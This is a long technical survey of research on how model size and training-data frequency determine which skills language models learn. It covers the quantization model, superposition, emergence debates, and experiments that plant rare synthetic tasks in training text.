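The division scores overstate the weaker models' ability, because the team graded only the whole-number part of each answer, and about half of the answers were 0.

The largest differences are between models of similar size. Pythia got 4 per cent of subtractions right and the smaller Llama model got 96 per cent, so most of that gap must come from training or design. The larger Llama model was much better than the smaller one at multiplication and much worse at division. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the larger model's size may have helped it develop a more sophisticated set of rules, because switching rules off affected it more than GPT-J or Pythia. They did not test this,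 and the smaller Llama model responded much like the larger one.

The team also followed Pythia through training, starting with the saved copy from step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest they examined that was good at arithmetic. The rules built up gradually, and they already accounted for most of the correct answers in that first copy. The team found no sign that the model had started with a different method and replaced it later.

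These results cover only short sums whose answers fit in a single token, not the larger numbers and multi-step problems that also appear in text. The researchers note that models that split numbers into separate digits might calculate differently.

### When larger models do worse

Inverse scaling is when performance on a task gets worse as models grow. The larger Llama model doing worse at division than the smaller one is a small example, although two models are too few to establish a trend. A clearer case is a prompt with many wrong labels, where a model that largely ignores the examples can beat a larger one that learns from them. Whether learning from the examples counts as a success depends on whether the test intends the model to follow them.

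*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, a 2023 paper by Jason Wei and three co-authors, describes how performance can fall as models get larger and then recover in still larger ones.

By contrast, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* that implicit reasoning improved with model size and then declined. Implicit reasoning here means inferring a new fact from known ones without writing out the steps. For example, if Ann is Bo's mother and Bo is Cy's father, then Ann is Cy's grandmother.

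The team trained models with 300,000 to 1.3 billion parameters only on facts of this kind, each consisting of two entities and the relation between them. In the main experiments, they replaced all names with random numbers so that a model could not use the words as clues. They then tested each model on 1,000 ten-option multiple-choice questions about facts left out of the training data.

One experiment used 310,116 facts from Freebase, a database of general knowledge. Larger models always fitted the training facts better. After long training, however, loss on unseen facts fell as model size increased up to a point, then rose with further increases in size. The largest models had overfitted, meaning they had learned the training facts in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

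Extra parameters do not necessarily harm reasoning in themselves, because larger models could match the best result when the researchers took each model at its best point in training. The researchers therefore define the optimal size as the smallest that can reach roughly the best possible loss.

To predict that size, they measured how hard it is to search the network of facts. For *E* entities, their measure is

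*H* = *E* × (log₂ *λ* + *Hᵣ*)

where *λ* reflects how many onward links there are to choose from at each entity, and *Hᵣ* is the uncertainty about which type of relation comes next. Suppose that each of 10,000 entities has eight outgoing links, all of different types. Then *λ* is 8, both terms are 3 bits, and *H* is 60,000 bits. In the experiments, each extra bit raised the optimal size by about 124 parameters, so 60,000 bits correspond to roughly 7.4 million parameters. A straight line accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in optimal size, and it also gave a good prediction for the Freebase facts.

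That is about 0.008 bits per parameter, compared with the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for stored facts. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures how hard a search is and the second measures how much information is stored.

Models below the optimal size did worse even after long training, so undertraining is an unlikely explanation. The training data also contained no other kinds of text that could have crowded out the facts. This looks like a real limit on what a small model can do, but it may be a limit more on the facts a model applies rules to than on the rules themselves. Raising the number of rules from 5 to 50 hardly changed the optimal size, whereas adding facts, entities or types of relation increased it.

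The decline in the largest models probably matters less for ordinary language models. In the main experiments, each model trained for 10,000 steps on 1,024 facts per step, so it saw each of 100,000 facts about 100 times, far more often than most web text is repeated. The pattern was also noisier when the researchers wrote the Freebase facts as English sentences. Wang and colleagues caution that their results do not apply directly to models trained on large text collections.

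## A theory in which skills are learned in order of use

Wei guesses that small models lack facts and rules for different reasons. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat facts and rules as the same kind of thing. In their theory, everything a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, and models learn the most frequently used pieces first. Larger models follow the same order but learn more of the pieces.

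They call each piece a quantum, after Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. One quantum might be knowing the name of Azerbaijan's capital, and another might be the ability to continue a sequence of numbers.

### Three hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues start from these hypotheses:

1. Predicting text requires many separate quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
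2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others. A well-trained model learns the most useful ones first, so extra size adds quanta from further down the list.
3. The frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law.

Under the third hypothesis, the share of tokens that call for the *k*-th most used quantum is

*pₖ* ∝ 1/*k*^(*a*+1)

where *a* is a positive number that sets how quickly use falls off. If *a* were 1, the tenth quantum would come up a hundredth as often as the first.

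The theory treats a quantum the same way whether it is a fact or a rule. If an obscure fact and a complicated rule are equally useful for prediction, models should learn both at about the same model size. The theory therefore extends Wei's first guess from facts to skills. It leaves no separate role for the second guess, because the complexity of a rule does not affect when a model learns it.

### From frequency to loss

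The scaling law follows in four steps.

1. Assume that each token calls for one quantum, and that knowing it lowers the loss on that token by a fixed amount *s*.
2. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta misses this saving whenever a token calls for a later one. Its excess loss, meaning its loss above the unpredictability of the text, is *s* × (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …).
3. When *n* is large, that sum is proportional to the area under the curve 1/*k*^(*a*+1) beyond *n*, which is 1/(*a* × *n*^*a*). The excess loss is therefore proportional to 1/*n*^*a*.
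4. Assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. Then *n* is proportional to the number of parameters, *N*, and the excess loss is proportional to 1/*N*^*a*.

The rarest quantum a model learns then has a frequency proportional to 1/*N*^(*a*+1), the same form as Gu and colleagues' threshold frequency. Michaud and colleagues also replaced the fixed saving in step 1 with one in which rarer quanta save more each time they come up, and the result was still close to a power law.

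The Pythia models had a measured exponent of 0.083. With that exponent, ten times as many parameters would cut the excess loss by about 17 per cent (10^−0.083 ≈ 0.83), and halving it would take about 4,200 times as many.

The true exponent is probably higher. Michaud and colleagues appear to have fitted the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove, and this makes the decline look slower than it is. The corrected Chinchilla formula separates out that part and gives an exponent of 0.348. The two values imply very different tails:

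| Exponent *a* | Cut in excess loss from ten times the parameters | Tokens that call for a quantum beyond the first million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 17 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 0.348 | 55 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

With the lower exponent, a model that had learned a million quanta would still lack what it needed for almost a third of all tokens, while with the higher one it would have nearly everything. So even if the theory is right, the length of the tail depends heavily on an exponent that is hard to measure.

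### From frequency to data

A similar argument gives the effect of more data. Suppose that a model has to see a quantum in use *τ* times to learn it. A dataset of *D* examples contains about *D* × *pₖ* uses of the *k*-th quantum, so the last one the model learns is the one for which *D* × *pₙ* = *τ*. Since *pₙ* is proportional to 1/*n*^(*a*+1), the number of quanta learned is proportional to *D*^(1/(*a*+1)). Putting this into step 3 above gives

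excess loss ∝ 1/*D*^(*a*/(*a*+1))

The exponent *a*/(*a*+1) is always smaller than *a*, so loss should fall more slowly with data than with parameters. If *a* is 0.348, the data exponent should be 0.258.

The argument about repetition applies best to a model that trains on the same dataset many times. Large language models mostly train on each document once, so more data also means more training steps. Michaud and colleagues get the same exponent in that case by assuming that a quantum used half as often takes twice as many steps to learn.

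### A puzzle built to fit the theory

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data, where they could choose the quanta and their frequencies. They used parity problems, in which a network has to work out whether certain positions in a string of bits contain an odd or even number of 1s.

Each string had 600 bits. The first 500 showed which of 500 subtasks to solve, and the other 100 were random. Each subtask depended on a different set of three of those 100 bits, and the network had to learn from examples which three. The researchers set *a* to 0.4, so the most common subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

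The researchers trained simple networks, each with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, on 500 subtasks. The loss on any one subtask stayed level and then dropped suddenly once the network was large enough or had enough data. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order from most to least frequent, and the average loss over all the subtasks fell smoothly. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because a network's random starting values affect which subtasks it learns.

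The experiment shows that many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth scaling law. But the researchers built the data to satisfy their hypotheses, and they made all the subtasks equally difficult, so the experiment could not show whether difficulty also affects the order of learning.

### Most tokens improve gradually

The next test used real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens outside their training data. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the tokens.

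Losses close to zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them. They contributed little to the average, most of which came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gives the correct token a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000. Losses in the parity puzzle fell into two groups, one for solved subtasks and one for unsolved ones, but losses on real text did not.

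The researchers then tracked the loss on individual tokens from the smallest model to the largest. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the gradual tokens depend on several quanta. Predicting the next word in a conversation between two physicists, for example, might require grammar, some physics and a sense of who is speaking. If models acquire these at different sizes, loss on the word falls in stages as size increases. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call such tokens polygenic and those that depend on a single quantum monogenic.

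The theory counts a sharp drop in loss as one quantum and a gradual decline as several. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because no individual curve could contradict it. Michaud and colleagues concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process. They also warn that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they trained only one model of each size.

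### Sorting predictions into skills

If quanta exist, researchers should be able to find them inside a trained model. Michaud and colleagues looked for them using gradients. The gradient for a token is a list showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that token. Two predictions that use the same part of the network should have similar gradients, even if the texts have little in common.

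The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. They compared the gradients for every pair of tokens and used a standard algorithm to sort the tokens into 400 clusters. Many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model continued numerical sequences, though the numbers differed. In most clusters, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a consistent reason. When the researchers applied the method to a small model trained on TinyStories, one cluster consisted of commas after phrases such as "One day".

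The sizes of the clusters offer a rough test of the third hypothesis. If each cluster is a quantum, a log-log graph of cluster size against rank should be a straight line with a slope of −(*a* + 1). The measured exponent of 0.083 implies a slope of about −1.08, and the researchers found −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

That is too imprecise to be much of a test. The Chinchilla exponent implies a slope of −1.35, which fits the clusters equally well. When the team applied the method to the parity puzzle, where they knew the slope should be −1.4, they got about −1.1. The clusters also came only from tokens that a very small model already predicted well, so they cannot show what else larger models learn.

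### Exponents that do not match

The theory's clearest numerical prediction is how the exponents for size and data are related, but measurements do not support it very well. The table's figures for the parity puzzle and Pythia describe how loss fell with training steps rather than with data, but the theory predicts the same exponent for both.

| Source | Size exponent *a* | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
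|---|---|---|---|
| Parity puzzle | 0.4 (chosen by the researchers) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Pythia | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues noted that the original Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to their prediction than to the rival idea that the two exponents are equal. The corrected exponents are closer to the rival idea. Michaud and colleagues also compared exponents from many other studies and judged them too inconsistent to decide between the two.

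Part of the discrepancy in the parity puzzle arose because networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason in *Physics of Skill Learning*, a later paper that Michaud co-wrote. They trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the expected ten times. The network began to make rapid progress on the rarer task just as it finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the domino effect.

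Their explanation involves the optimiser, which uses gradients to adjust the parameters. With the simplest optimiser, a task that comes up a tenth as often produces updates a tenth as large. Adam, the optimiser they used, rescales updates so that weak gradients can still produce large ones. At first the common task has a much stronger gradient and determines most of the updates. Once the network has learned it, that gradient almost vanishes, and the rare task gets nearly full-sized updates.

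If skills are learned one at a time in this way, learning *n* of them takes time proportional to *n*, and the exponent for training steps becomes *a* instead of *a*/(*a*+1). This agrees better with the corrected Chinchilla fit. But when Liu and colleagues repeated the 500-task puzzle with several optimiser settings, the exponents from the best settings mostly fell between the two predictions. This objection does not rule out the list of quanta, but the theory needs to better explain how long each one takes to learn.

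*Physics of Skill Learning* also drops the assumption that skills are independent. For instance, long multiplication requires addition, so a model may make no progress on multiplication until it has learned addition. The 2023 paper had already acknowledged that quanta might form a hierarchy instead of a list. In a hierarchy, a model may learn a rule late, even one it needs often, because it has to learn the component skills first. This explanation is closer to Wei's guess about complex heuristics than to the guess about rare facts.

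Skills can also interfere with one another. In one of the paper's simulations, each skill corresponds to a direction in which the parameters have to move. When there are more skills than independent directions, some skills' directions partly oppose each other. Training on common skills can then prevent the network from learning a rarer one, or even leave it worse at that skill than random guessing.

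### Skills that are common but hard to learn

In Michaud's derivation, extra parameters only provide room for more quanta. The 2023 paper lists this as a limitation, because larger networks also learn more from the same amount of data. If some skills are hard to discover during training, a small model might fail to learn a skill that it needs very often to predict text.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found skills that fit this description. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size, each starting from different random parameters. In one test, the prompt listed the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9.

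Every run with 160 million or 410 million parameters eventually learned to do this, while some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between runs of the same size. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model.

The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads. Before it, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the prompt. Afterwards, some focused on the previous token and others on the place to copy from. The researchers then took the copy of the model saved just before the jump and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from the later copy. This produced most of the improvement, so the earlier copy already had most of what it needed apart from those attention patterns.

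Similar jumps appeared in three other tests. One required the model to work out who receives something, as in "When Ann and Bo got home, Bo gave the keys to".

Rarity is a poor explanation for the failures on the repetition test, because text repeats itself constantly. When Michaud's team clustered predictions, they excluded those a model could make by copying, partly because there were so many. A limit on what small models can represent doesn't explain the failures either, at sizes where some runs succeeded. The models that failed at those sizes had enough parameters for the skill but did not learn it during training.

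In a second experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on 16 rules that all came up equally often. Each training string had 16 random bits followed by 16 more, and each rule set one of the later bits to the parity of three of the earlier ones. The networks still learned the rules one at a time, in sudden steps and in an order that changed from run to run. When the researchers steered the network's attention towards the correct positions, it learned the whole task almost immediately.

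The difficulty depended on how many of the earlier bits the network had to search for. Rules that used very few of them, or nearly all, were always learnable. Rules that used an intermediate number became harder as the strings got longer, and the networks could not learn them with 32 bits. Networks with more attention heads learned faster, provided each head was large enough.

These results fit Wei's second guess better than his first, because the skills combine information from particular places in the context and involve no rare facts. But the rule for repetition is simple once a model has found it, and every run with 160 million parameters found it. The experiments therefore show that size can make a common rule easier to discover, but not how much this contributes to the difference between models with 1 billion and 100 billion parameters.

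### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The quantization model offers an explanation. An ability should appear suddenly as models grow if it depends on one quantum, or on several close together in the order, and should improve gradually if it depends on quanta scattered through the order. In principle, researchers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help a model predict its training text.

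Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a test requires a ten-token answer and gives credit only if every token is right. For simplicity, assume errors on different tokens are independent.

| Accuracy on each token | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
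| 70 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 98 per cent | 82 per cent |

The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A score that gave credit for each correct token would show no jump. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer says that larger models perform better, but that there is no evidence of the whole being greater than the sum of its parts.

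The argument works well against jumps in all-or-nothing scores, but it does not cover the sudden drops in the parity puzzle or in Gu and colleagues' experiments with biographies. Those were drops in loss, which reflects partial progress. The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia are less clear, because they were measured in the probability of the right token. A very low probability can grow a thousandfold while the loss steadily falls, and still look flat on an ordinary graph. Their experiment with strings of bits avoids this problem because it measured loss.

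Some abilities may also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a certain number of layers, no matter how its answers are scored. This supports Wei's suggestion that depth helps with complex functions, although the problem is artificial and doesn't show how often ordinary text requires the extra layers.

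Chance also affects how sudden an ability looks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined tasks that require a model to handle longer inputs than it saw in training. When the researchers trained many models of the same size from different starting points, the results fell into two groups, one good and one poor. Someone who trains one model at each size might therefore see a smooth improvement or a sudden breakthrough, depending on which group each model falls into.

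The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that better metrics smooth out some jumps but do not remove the division between successful and unsuccessful runs. Michaud and colleagues had said that their sharp token curves needed to be tested with repeated runs like these. The runs suggest that some abilities are close to all-or-nothing in any one model, while the chance of acquiring them rises more gradually with size. An average over many runs would then look smooth even though no individual model improved smoothly.

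However, Gu and colleagues found sudden changes for random facts as well as for a rule, so we can't tell from suddenness which of Wei's guesses is right.

### Too many features for the available dimensions

The quantization model assumes that a small model lacks some pieces entirely. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, explain the scaling law by assuming that a small model has all the pieces but represents them less clearly. A model describes each token and its context with a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. If every feature of the text had its own independent direction, a model of width 4,000 could represent only 4,000 features. In superposition, a model represents many more by letting their directions overlap, so that activating one feature slightly activates others. When there are many more directions than the width *m*, the typical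 squared overlap is about 1/*m*. Doubling the width therefore halves both the interference between features and the loss it causes.

The researchers tested this in a small network that compressed a list of features and then reconstructed it. When they trained it to avoid overlap, it kept the most common features and ignored the rest, and the loss followed the same formula as in the quantization model. When they encouraged overlap, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m* for many patterns of feature frequency, as long as the frequencies were not too uneven.

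They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters and found that the directions for different tokens overlapped in the output layer. The part of the loss that depended on size fell as 1/*m*^0.91, close to the prediction. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 for the Chinchilla models.

This is a simple explanation for why most tokens improve gradually, since extra width makes every feature a little clearer. It also weakens the case for the tail guess, because the loss would fall much the same way even if rare features were not especially numerous. But Liu, Liu and Gore did not solve their model exactly, and it leaves out the layers in which a language model processes its context. Those layers may contribute a similar amount to the loss, and because developers usually increase depth and width together, the two effects can't be told apart from the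 measured exponent.

### Prediction as compression

In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a power law by treating a language model as a text compressor. A token's loss in bits is roughly the space needed to store it using the model's predictions, so a lower loss means a smaller file. As in Gu and colleagues' knapsack argument, a compressor with limited room should start with the patterns that save the most space. Syntax comes first because every sentence uses it, followed by common knowledge and then rarer knowledge.

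In their mathematical model of text, syntax has a fixed number of parameters, while the amount of knowledge keeps growing as the text gets longer. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the excess loss of an ideal learner is at most

*K*/*D*^(*a*/(*a*+1)) + *S*/*D*

where *D* is the number of sentences, and *K* and *S* are constants for knowledge and syntax. Their formula uses a different symbol for the exponent, but this is the same quantity in Michaud's notation. If *a* is 0.348, a hundred times as much data shrinks the syntax term by 99 per cent and the knowledge term by only about 70 per cent. Most of the remaining loss then comes from knowledge.

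For model size, they ignore syntax and ask how an ideal model would divide a limited number of bits among pieces of knowledge. The excess loss is again proportional to 1/*C*^*a*, where *C* is the model's capacity. The agreement with the quantization model is not independent evidence for either theory, because both assume that frequencies follow a power law.

Pan and colleagues tested the consequences of that assumption more directly. They trained models on invented biographies, as Allen-Zhu and Li had done, but made some people appear much more often than others. Small models reduced their loss only on the most common people, and larger models gradually learned the rarer ones. Even after long training, each model failed on people who appeared less often than a certain threshold. When everyone appeared equally often, the loss stayed almost level until the models reached a critical size, then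 dropped sharply and levelled off again.

This account is the most favourable to Wei's first guess, since it leaves rare knowledge as the main thing a larger model adds. But that conclusion follows partly from how the theory is set up. The only rules it includes are those of syntax, which are limited in number and come up in every sentence, so a model learns them early. The theory has no category for rare rules or for common rules that are hard to discover.

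## Rare tasks planted in the training text

Michaud and colleagues' theory ranks skills by how often text requires them, but it doesn't explain why a small model learns so little from the rare examples it sees. Each example changes the model's parameters a little. Huang and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, Stanford and other institutions, study what happens to those changes. They first argue from the scaling law that more data cannot make up for a lack of size. They then use a very simple network to explain why, and test the explanation by planting artificial tasks in the training text of real language models.

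### More data does not close the gap

In the scaling law, *L* = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ, the data term disappears with unlimited data. A small model with *S* parameters can therefore get no closer to *L*₀ than *A*/*S*ᵃ, which is its floor. A larger model with a limited training budget has to pay both terms, but it can still end up below that floor:

1. With a fixed compute budget, 1 per cent more parameters means about 1 per cent fewer tokens.
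2. That trade lowers the size term by about *a* per cent and raises the data term by about *b* per cent. At the best balance the two changes cancel out, so *a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ = *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ.
3. The data term is then *a*/*b* times the size term, and together they come to (1 + *a*/*b*) × *A*/*N*ᵃ.
4. This is below the small model's floor when *N*/*S* is greater than (1 + *a*/*b*)^(1/*a*).

With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss 0.357 nats above *L*₀ even with unlimited text. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the compute-optimal amount of about 145 billion tokens, has a slightly lower loss, because its parameter and data terms add up to 0.354 nats.

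The ratio of sizes depends on the exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, which give a ratio of about 10, while the corrected fit gives about 7. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits 217 of the training runs and gets exponents of about 0.35 and 0.46, which give a ratio of about 5.

Huang and colleagues quote 0.46 and 0.51 as the exponents in the loss formula, which would make the ratio about 4, but this seems to be a mix-up. In the Chinchilla paper, these are estimates of how fast the best model size (0.46) and the best amount of data (0.51) grow with compute. The argument still holds, because any positive exponents give some ratio beyond which the larger model does better.

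A more serious doubt is whether the formula should add separate terms for size and data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the two interact, and it usually predicts runs outside the fitted range more accurately. In one comparison, its error in extrapolating to more data was less than half that of the Chinchilla formula. Such a formula can still give each model size a floor, but at a different height.

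Even if the argument holds, the larger model could be slightly better on nearly every token, as in Liu, Liu and Gore's theory, rather than learning whole tasks that the small model misses. Telling these two possibilities apart requires data in which the tasks are known.

### Ranking features by usefulness

Huang and colleagues therefore built a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It takes in 1,024 random numbers, compresses them into *N* numbers, and uses those to perform one of up to 32 tasks. *N* is the network's width, used here as the measure of its size. Each task's answer depends on its own set of features, which are weighted sums of the inputs. A feature's strength is how much the squared error on its task rises if the network leaves it out.

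The average loss is then the sum of each missing feature's strength multiplied by the frequency of its task. The researchers call this product the feature's utility. Since every feature takes up one of the *N* numbers, the best possible network keeps the *N* features with the highest utility. This is close to Gu and colleagues' knapsack argument and to Michaud's ordered list of quanta, except that a single task can now have several parts that networks start to learn at different sizes.

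Suppose there are three tasks, with frequencies of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. Each has features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. As the network gets wider, it adds features in this order:

| Width | Feature added | Frequency × strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, strongest feature | 0.7 × 1 | 0.700 |
| 2 | Middle task, strongest feature | 0.25 × 1 | 0.250 |
| 3 | Common task, next feature | 0.7 × 1/4 | 0.175 |
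| 4 | Common task, next feature | 0.7 × 1/9 | 0.078 |
| 5 | Middle task, next feature | 0.25 × 1/4 | 0.063 |
| 6 | Rare task, strongest feature | 0.05 × 1 | 0.050 |
| 7 | Common task, next feature | 0.7 × 1/16 | 0.044 |

The rare task gets its first feature only at width 6. A network of width 5 captures 83 per cent of the common task's total strength and 76 per cent of the middle task's, but none of the rare task's. The same network would be large enough to learn the rare task if it trained on that task alone. It would then keep the task's five strongest features and capture 89 per cent of its strength, so the mixture of tasks prevents it from learning the rare one.

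Changing the mixture can therefore have the same effect as adding width. If the rare task's share of the examples rose from 5 to 8 per cent, and the other two tasks' shares shrank in proportion, the rare task's strongest feature would enter at width 4 instead of width 6.

Complexity also affects the ranking, a role it did not have in Michaud's derivation. In this theory, a complex task is one whose strength is spread over many features. For example, if a task makes up 20 per cent of the examples and has ten features with a strength of 0.1 each, each feature has a utility of 0.02. A task that makes up 5 per cent of the examples and has a single feature of strength 1 has a utility of 0.05, so the network learns the rarer task first.

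Simulations matched the ranking closely. In the simplest version, each of 32 tasks had one feature of equal strength, so a network of width *N* should learn exactly the *N* most common tasks, and the networks did so almost perfectly. When the researchers made the rarer tasks more complex, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still predicted the loss on each task. When they made the frequencies more unequal, networks used their width for extra features of the common tasks before learning rarer tasks. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* reports that only large enough networks learned tasks that made up 0.25 per cent of the data.

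The team extended some runs from 100,000 steps to 1 million, at six widths from 8 to 256, but the loss on the tasks that did not fit stayed near that of a network that always gives the average answer. Undertraining therefore does not explain why the narrow networks failed.

The simple network has two advantages over a language model. Its examples are labeled with the task they belong to, and its tasks share no features. In real text, grammar helps with almost every prediction, so a rare task may need fewer new features than the theory assumes.

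### How common tasks undo rare ones

The ranking describes the result of training but not the process. After each batch of examples, training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that batch. Common tasks appear in nearly every batch, so they account for most of the adjustment.

Huang and colleagues proved that the push from the common tasks can be no larger than

2√(*uδ*)

where *δ* is the loss that remains on the common tasks, weighted by frequency, and *u* is the highest utility among their features. As the network masters the common tasks, *δ* shrinks and the limit on the push shrinks with it. A hundredfold fall in *δ* lowers the limit tenfold. A wide network can reach this stage because it has room for nearly all the useful features of the common tasks. After that, most updates from common examples are weak, and what the network learns from rare examples can build up.

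A narrow network never has enough room, so *δ* stays high. It can still reach a balance where the updates from the common tasks cancel out on average, but when a rare example moves it away from that balance, training on the common tasks moves it back. At width 5 in the table above, the network could learn the rare feature (utility 0.050) only by dropping the middle task's weaker feature (utility 0.063). That swap would raise the average loss, so further training would reverse it. At width 6, the network keeps the rare feature because the alternative is the common task's fourth feature, which has a lower utility (0.044).

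The team illustrates the forgetting with a single neuron and two tasks that pull it in perpendicular directions. A rare example turns the neuron slightly towards the rare task, and each common example then removes a fixed share of that turn. If the share is 1 per cent, 37 per cent of the turn remains after 100 common examples and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. The neuron has almost returned to its old position by the time the next rare example arrives. The researchers call this an "update-and-forget loop". In their simulation, the common task made up 90 per cent of the examples. Adding a second neuron ended the loop because each neuron could specialise in a different task.

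### Equal frequency, longer gaps

If forgetting matters, a network should learn less from rare examples when they are spaced further apart, even if their total number stays the same. The optimal learner in the knapsack argument would not be affected, because spacing doesn't change what is worth storing. Varying the spacing is therefore a good way to distinguish forgetting from limited capacity.

Huang and colleagues kept the rare task at about 0.06 per cent of all examples and varied the gap between its appearances. At one extreme, a batch of 512 examples contained about 20 rare ones every 64 steps. At the other, the task was absent for 1,280 steps and then about 400 rare examples appeared in one batch.

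Longer gaps between batches of rare examples worsened learning at every width, but far more in narrow networks. A narrow network learned some of the task from each batch, then lost nearly all of it before the next one. A wide network lost less and could add to what remained. The gaps had little effect on the common tasks.

Longer gaps between rare batches could do some harm even if the network forgot nothing, because the optimiser limits how far a single batch can move the parameters. The network therefore probably learns less from one batch with 400 rare examples than from 20 batches with 20 each. But the team also tracked what the network retained between the rare batches, and narrow networks gradually lost what they had learned. Earlier research on networks that learn one task after another also found that wider networks forget less, although the benefit diminishes as width increases.

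### Planting tasks in real text

Huang and colleagues next looked for the same behaviour in language models. The frequency of a natural task is hard to measure because the same task can appear in text in many forms. They therefore invented two tasks that ordinary text is very unlikely to contain, and planted examples of them in the training text at controlled frequencies.

The researchers picked 100 random tokens from the vocabulary and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. Every planted example consisted of three tokens at the start of a passage, followed by an end-of-document marker. In the comparison task, the third token showed whether the first token's number was smaller than the second's. For example, in "address analyze pony", "pony" meant that it was smaller, while "provisional" in its place would have meant that it was not.

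In the modular addition task, the third token stood for the sum of the first two, starting again from 0 after 99. If the first two tokens stood for 62 and 75, which add up to 137, the third would stand for 37.

Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the team used half for training and the other half for testing. Guessing would get about 50 per cent of the comparisons right and 1 per cent of the additions. A model that had only memorised the training pairs would have no stored answers for the test pairs, so high test accuracy requires learning something like the underlying rule.

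The models used the OLMo design and were trained on Dolma, a large public text collection. The longest runs covered 210 billion tokens in about 50,000 batches. The last column below shows those 210 billion tokens divided by each model's number of parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7 million | 8 | 64 | 30,000 |
| 20M | 29 million | 16 | 192 | 7,300 |
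| 300M | 371 million | 16 | 1,024 | 570 |
| 1B | 1.3 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 160 |
| 4B | 4.7 billion | 16 | 4,096 | 45 |

The rate of planted examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. In the comparison runs, a batch held about 4.2 million tokens, so even one example per batch is very rare. At that rate, a model would see each of the 5,000 training pairs about ten times over 50,000 batches.

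Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better than smaller ones. They had lower loss on the training pairs and higher accuracy on unseen pairs, so they were not just better at memorizing particular examples. On modular addition, only larger models reached high accuracy on unseen pairs, and only when the task appeared often in their training text.

To see how realistic the planted frequencies were, the researchers compared the planted task, comparing numbers, with two natural ones. One was to continue phrases such as "it has increased from 40 to" with a larger number, and the other was to add numbers below 100. They estimated how often each task appeared in the training text and found that the models learned the more frequent tasks first, whether planted or natural.

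The spacing of examples mattered here too. The team planted one comparison in every batch, 10 in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth, so the total stayed the same. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones raised the models' loss on the task. Larger models also kept more of what they had learned between batches that contained the task.

### The same overall loss, but different skills

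These runs qualify an earlier finding by Xia and colleagues that OPT models with the same overall loss made similar predictions, whatever their size. Huang and colleagues ran a similar check by plotting each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on ordinary web text.

When comparisons appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models with the same loss on ordinary text were roughly equally good at comparisons, whatever their size, though larger models improved faster at both. At one example per batch, smaller models followed the same curve as larger ones at first, then stopped improving at comparisons even as their loss on ordinary text continued to fall. Larger models were then better at comparisons than smaller models with the same loss on ordinary text.

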